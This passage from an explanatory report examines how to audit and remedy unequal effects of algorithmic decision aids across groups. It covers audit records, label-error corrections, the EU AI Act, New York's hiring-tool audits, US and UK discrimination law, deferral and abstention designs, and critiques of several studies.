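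Withholding an aid from a group it harms may protect that group. In *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024) consider medical algorithms that are less accurate for people who are under-represented in the training data. Using the algorithms for everyone could harm those people, but waiting until they work equally well for everyone would lead to deaths in the groups they already serve well. For the cases they examine, Vandersluis and Savulescu defend using the algorithms only for the groups they serve well, as long as hospitals tell the excluded patients why, offer them additional services and urgently collect the missing data.

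In the table of four aids, the hospital could use Aid 3 only for group A and leave group B's care unchanged. That would produce 124 wrong decisions, fewer than using any one aid for everyone, and make neither group worse off. But the gap between the groups would grow from 10 points to 22. If the hospital could also use Aid 4 for group B, wrong decisions would fall to 102, and group A would gain 12 points and group B 11. This would remove much of the conflict between the standards, but the hospital would be choosing each patient's aid by group membership, which some people consider wrong in itself and discrimination law may forbid.

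## What can an auditor require, and what can be changed?

An auditor can apply any of these standards only if somebody has kept the right records. An organisation can run a decision aid for years without keeping most of them.

### Six records

| Record | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Unaided decision | Compare decisions with and without the aid |
| Advice | Check the algorithm's accuracy for each group and how far people follow it |
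| Reject score | Compare cases on either side of the threshold in a deferral system |
| Final decision | Measure what people decide once they have the aid |
| Outcome | Tell whether a decision was right |
| Group membership | Do all of this separately for each group |

Unaided decisions are the hardest data to get, because staff stop making them once the aid is in use. A hospital could ask doctors to write down a first judgement before the advice appears. But doctors who know advice is coming may take less care over that judgement, which would make the aid look better than it is.

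The hospital could instead withhold the aid from a random share of cases. Withholding it from 10% of cases is less disruptive than withholding it from half, but it makes the standard error of each group's effect about 1.7 times as large. A small group would need about 2.8 times as many cases for the same precision.

An auditor also needs to know which version of the model produced each piece of advice. Otherwise the estimate may average the effects of two different versions.

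### When nobody recorded the group

Without information about group membership, an auditor can estimate the average effect, or the effect at each clinic or on each type of scanner. These estimates may reveal a fault that mostly affects one group, but they can't show the size of the group effect.

Researchers often infer race from surnames and neighbourhoods. Such labels are sometimes wrong, and the errors make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose a share *a* of the people labelled A really belong to A, and a share *b* of those labelled B really belong to B. If wrongly labelled people respond to the aid like the rest of their true group, then

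measured difference = (a + b − 1) × true difference.

In the earlier clinic example, the aid raised accuracy by 10 points for group A and lowered it by 2 points for group B. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.8, the auditor would measure a change of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 points for people labelled A. For people labelled B, the auditor would measure −0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 0.4 points, so the harm to group B would look like a small gain.

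The auditor could divide the measured difference of 8.4 points by 0.7 to recover the true 12. This requires estimating *a* and *b* from a sample of people whose real group membership is known. The correction also divides the standard error by 0.7, so the auditor needs about twice as many cases for the same precision.

The correction fails if the aid affects wrongly labelled people differently from correctly labelled members of the same group. When labels depend on neighbourhood, for example, B members who live in mostly A districts will often be labelled A, and they may also attend better-equipped clinics. An auditor who doubts that the effects are the same can report a range. If the aid's average effect on A members wrongly labelled B could be anywhere from 0 to +20 points, its effect on correctly labelled B members is between −4.5 and +0.5 points. This range still leaves out B members who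 were labelled A. Asking a random sample of patients for their race may be more useful than improving the guesses.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, but as of December 2026 the main duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

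Once the duties apply, *Article 10* will require developers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take measures against them. Developers will also have to give users instructions that state the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate", according to the European Commission's text of *Article 13*. A developer could meet this requirement by reporting rates from tests of the model alone.

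Organisations that use a system will have to monitor it, assign trained people to oversee it, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk covered by the Act. The Commission's text of *Article 26* also requires them to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many audits of effects. If the outcome is a new offence within two years, a court could lawfully delete the logs of the system's advice before anyone knows whether the advice was right.

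Some organisations, including many public bodies, must also assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. The law firm Steptoe says this assessment must name the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring organisations to examine effects on different groups, but the assessment only forecasts those effects. None of these duties requires anyone to measure how decisions would have turned out without the system.

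The July amendment does make such measurement easier. It allows organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Before, only developers of high-risk systems had this permission. An organisation may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. It must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, and it may not give other parties access. An outside auditor may therefore have to send calculations to the organisation to run instead of receiving the data.

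### New York's bias audits and US discrimination law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to have an independent audit of automated hiring tools within the year before they use them, and to publish a summary. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two:

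impact ratio = (group's selection rate) / (selection rate of the most selected group).

If a tool produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules set no minimum ratio.

These rates don't measure the tool's effect on selection. Suppose recruiters used to select 40% of men and 25% of women, and with the tool they select 30% and 24%. The audit would report a ratio of 0.80 for women. It would not show that the ratio used to be 0.63, or that the tool reduced the selection rate for both sexes. The rules cover only tools that dominate or replace human judgement, so an employer who treats a score as one consideration among several may not need an audit.

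Under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, workers can challenge a practice that causes a disparate impact, such as a test that far fewer women pass, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The usual evidence is a difference in selection rates. Federal guidelines from 1978 offered a rule of thumb that a group's rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate suggests a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary, but workers can still win if they show that the employer refused an alternative with less disparate impact. To show this, they must compare the groups' results under both practices, which is close to measuring how the effects of a practice differ between groups.

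Enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order did not change Title VII, so workers can still sue. People affected by tools in courts or child welfare have less protection. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals have not been able to sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the law on race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. In December 2025, the Justice Department also removed disparate-impact liability from its Title VI regulations.

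### Improve the advice, or the response to it?

Collecting more data can improve a model's advice about a group, but it does little to improve decisions if doctors give that advice little weight. Suppose better data cut the model's error rate for group B from 25% to 15%, but doctors give the advice only a tenth of the weight in their decisions. The doctors' error rate for the group then falls by only 1 percentage point.

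Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, separates response from benefit for organisations that can recommend an action but cannot make anyone take it. For people with given characteristics,

effect of the recommendation = responsiveness × benefit.

Responsiveness here is how much the recommendation raises the chance that the action happens, and benefit is how much the action improves the outcome. The formula assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the action, and that the records contain everything that influences both the action and the outcome.

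Zhou applied this to a San Francisco trial of text-message reminders. Households that receive food assistance must complete a yearly interview or lose their benefits, even if they are still eligible. Among the people a targeted programme would remind, the estimated benefit of attending the interview was broadly similar for white and nonwhite people, but the reminders increased attendance less for nonwhite people. Zhou suggests language barriers as one possible reason. If so, translating the messages or offering more interview times could help more than changing who gets a reminder.

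Estimated benefit and responsiveness were also more closely correlated for white recipients (0.68) than for nonwhite recipients (0.45). This correlation affects how many people a reminder helps, even when average responsiveness and average benefit stay the same. Suppose a reminder makes half of a group 10 percentage points more likely to attend and the other half 2 points more likely, and attending raises the chance of keeping benefits by 80 points for half of the group and 40 points for the rest. If the people who respond most also gain most from attending, the reminder helps 4.4 people in every hundred keep their benefits. If they gain least, it helps 2.8.

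These are correlations between a model's predictions. The estimated responses to the reminders were weak. Zhou reports that both correlations are significantly above zero, but this does not show that they differ from each other. Nobody has tested the redesigned outreach in the field.

An organisation may be able to reduce a gap by removing information from its targeting model. In a simulation, Zhou included a characteristic that predicted who would respond but not who would benefit, much as a postcode might reflect the distance to a clinic. Leaving it out reduced the gap between groups from 12.3 to 0.9 percentage points and lowered the total benefit by only 1.4%. In the simulation, both groups benefited equally from the action, so the loss could be larger in other settings.

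### Send more of a group's cases to people

In a deferral system, the owner can lower one group's threshold so that people review more of its cases. This helps if reviewers do better than the model on the extra cases, because a group's total gain is its deferral rate multiplied by the effect per deferred case.

Reviewers' time is limited, so reviewing more cases from one group usually means reviewing fewer from another. Suppose a clinic with 800 patients in group A and 200 in group B moves 20 reviews from A to B. If review would correct 12 more errors than it causes per 100 added cases, and 8 more per 100 dropped cases, group B gains 2.4 correct decisions (1.2 percentage points) and group A loses 1.6 (0.2 points). But if the old threshold already made the best use of reviewers' time, the added and dropped cases would benefit about equally from review, and moving a few reviews would barely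 change the total number of correct decisions.

Some methods change deferral rates as a side effect of another fairness goal. *The Coverage-Deferral Trade-Off* (2025) studies systems in which the model lists every answer it can't rule out. The system decides if the list has only one answer, and a human decides if it has both possible answers. A developer can calibrate the lists to contain the right answer in about 90% of cases overall, or calibrate them separately to reach at least 90% in each group. With separate calibration, a group whose cases are harder for the model needs longer lists, so more of its cases go to a human.

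Separate calibration increased the gap in deferral rates in all six datasets. In the German credit records, the gap between men and women rose from 6 to 25 percentage points. The paper reports that the deferral gap grew by 143% on average, while the gap in how often the lists contain the right answer shrank by 26%. This benefit is less reliable than one would expect from the 26% figure, because the second gap grew in three of the six datasets. Its average across the six published results fell only from 2.4 to 2.2 points.

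This study simulated reviewers who were equally accurate for everyone, so it can't show which group would end up with better decisions. A group with a higher deferral rate may get closer attention, or just a longer wait. The paper also cites an experiment by Cresswell and colleagues in which giving people lists calibrated to be equally reliable for each group increased disparities in their decisions.

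### Withhold advice or add a warning?

The effect of withholding advice depends on which cases an organisation withholds it from. In the earlier hospital trial, the aid improved results by 20 points on scans from new machines and worsened them by 10 points on the rest. New machines produced 80% of group A's scans and 20% of group B's.

| Policy | Effect on group A | Effect on group B |
|---|---|---|
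| Advice on every scan | +14 points | −4 points |
| No advice for group B | +14 points | 0 |
| No advice on old-machine scans | +16 points | +4 points |
| New machines for everyone, with advice | +20 points | +20 points |

Withholding advice on scans from old machines is better for both groups than withholding it from group B, and staff do not need to know which group a patient is in. But 80% of group B's patients would then get no advice, compared with 20% of group A's. Replacing the machines would cost much more.

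Developers often can't identify a faulty machine, so they use the model's own uncertainty to decide when to withhold advice. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, compare this approach, which they call selective abstention, with selective friction, which shows uncertain advice with a yellow warning flag. They measure uncertainty by entropy. If the model gives one of two answers the probability *p*, the entropy in bits is

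H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when both answers seem equally likely. With a threshold of 0.9 bits, the system would intervene whenever *p* is between about 32% and 68%.

Groups with less data often get more uncertain predictions, so a single uncertainty threshold can withhold advice from them more often. Sargeant and colleagues consider loan applicants who are equally likely to repay. Some get a quick decision with the model's help, while others wait for a loan officer who decides without it and cannot predict repayment any better. If the model's probabilities are also miscalibrated for one group, the system may withhold advice where the real uncertainty is low.

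They conclude that both approaches risk breaking UK discrimination law but that friction is legally preferable, because the decision-maker still sees a prediction for everyone. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a disadvantage can be lawful if it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, and a warning is easier to justify this way than withholding the prediction. Their argument rests on two hypothetical cases, about credit and reoffending, and they acknowledge that friction may not improve decisions, since people often misread information about uncertainty.

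The legal preference could conflict with what is best for the group. If the advice makes decisions worse in uncertain cases, a group with many such cases may be better off without it. An organisation should therefore measure how the advice affects decisions in uncertain cases in each group before choosing between the two.

### Tell people that the model may be biased

Another option is to show decision-makers how biased the model is. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* with 48 non-expert Americans, who decided whether to grant parole in simulated cases, both with and without help, in varying order. In one condition, the help was a recommendation. In another, participants also saw a chart of the model's supposed racial bias. The recommendations were right only half the time, and the charts were generated from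 random numbers.

For each participant, the researchers measured the absolute difference in accuracy between groups of parole candidates.

| | No help | Recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 59% | 60% |
| Gap by race | 26.6 points | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap by sex | 24.5 points | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 | about 14 |

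Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the last row suggests a simpler explanation, that the gaps shrank because they were calculated from more candidates. An unbiased participant might happen to judge three of four Black candidates correctly and two of four white candidates, which counts as a gap of 25 points. With 16 candidates of each race, such chance differences partly cancel out. The last row shows the average gap for unbiased participants who are right 60% of the time. That gap falls about as much as the gaps in the experiment did.

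The researchers report that a simulation before the study showed no significant distortion from the unequal numbers of decisions. But the charts showed only racial bias, and the gap by sex shrank too, which we would expect if the number of decisions caused the change. The experiment therefore gives little reason to believe that such charts reduce bias. Participants also found the system less usable with the chart, rating it 65 out of 100, compared with 73 without it. A new experiment could settle whether the charts reduce bias by giving every participant the same number of decisions in each condition.

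The evidence for other changes in presentation is somewhat better. In Green and Chen's online experiment, asking people to make a first prediction narrowed the racial difference in responsiveness. Allegheny County's default recommendation, which only a supervisor could override, probably narrowed the county's gap in investigations. Neither change requires treating people differently by race, but both take staff time.

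### When a remedy may itself discriminate

The most efficient remedy often uses the protected attribute. Zhou proves that an organisation that must recommend an action equally often in two groups generally needs a separate cutoff for each group to achieve the greatest total benefit. Calibrating a deferral system by group also requires knowing each person's group when a decision is made.

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden US employers to adjust scores on hiring tests or use different cutoffs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to reduce a disparity. Abandoning a test can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a promotion exam because white candidates did much better on it than Black candidates. Public bodies in other fields face constitutional limits, which are strictest for race. In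 the UK, treating someone worse because of race or sex is generally unlawful whatever the motive, but treating someone worse because of age can sometimes be justified.

An organisation can measure effects by group without making decisions by group. When the EU permits organisations to process sensitive data to correct a bias, it requires them to delete the data afterwards. An audit can meet that condition much more easily than a system that needs everyone's ethnicity indefinitely. An organisation can use group data to compare several designs, then adopt one that gives the same treatment to people who differ only by group. This is usually safer legally than setting separate cutoffs for each group, though a court may still ask why the organisation chose that design.

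Zhou's second case study takes this approach. Courts in Cook County, Illinois, used a grid of two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, to recommend which released defendants should have the strictest supervision, such as electronic monitoring. Zhou searched for a better grid that would still recommend the strictest supervision for about 18% of people. Zhou treated a missed court date as five times as bad as supervising one person and included no penalty for unfairness. Even so, the new grid cut the worst-case gap in supervision between groups from 5.7 to 2.5 percentage points.

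Separate grids by age reduced the gap only slightly further, to 2.2 or 2.3 points, and would require using age, a protected attribute. Allowing for some unrecorded influences on judges' decisions gave a gap of 2.6 points.

No court has tried the new grid, and the estimates assume that judges would respond to its recommendations much as they did to the old ones. The gap is also a difference in supervision rates between groups, so a court that adopted the grid would still need to measure whether it reduced missed hearings in each group.
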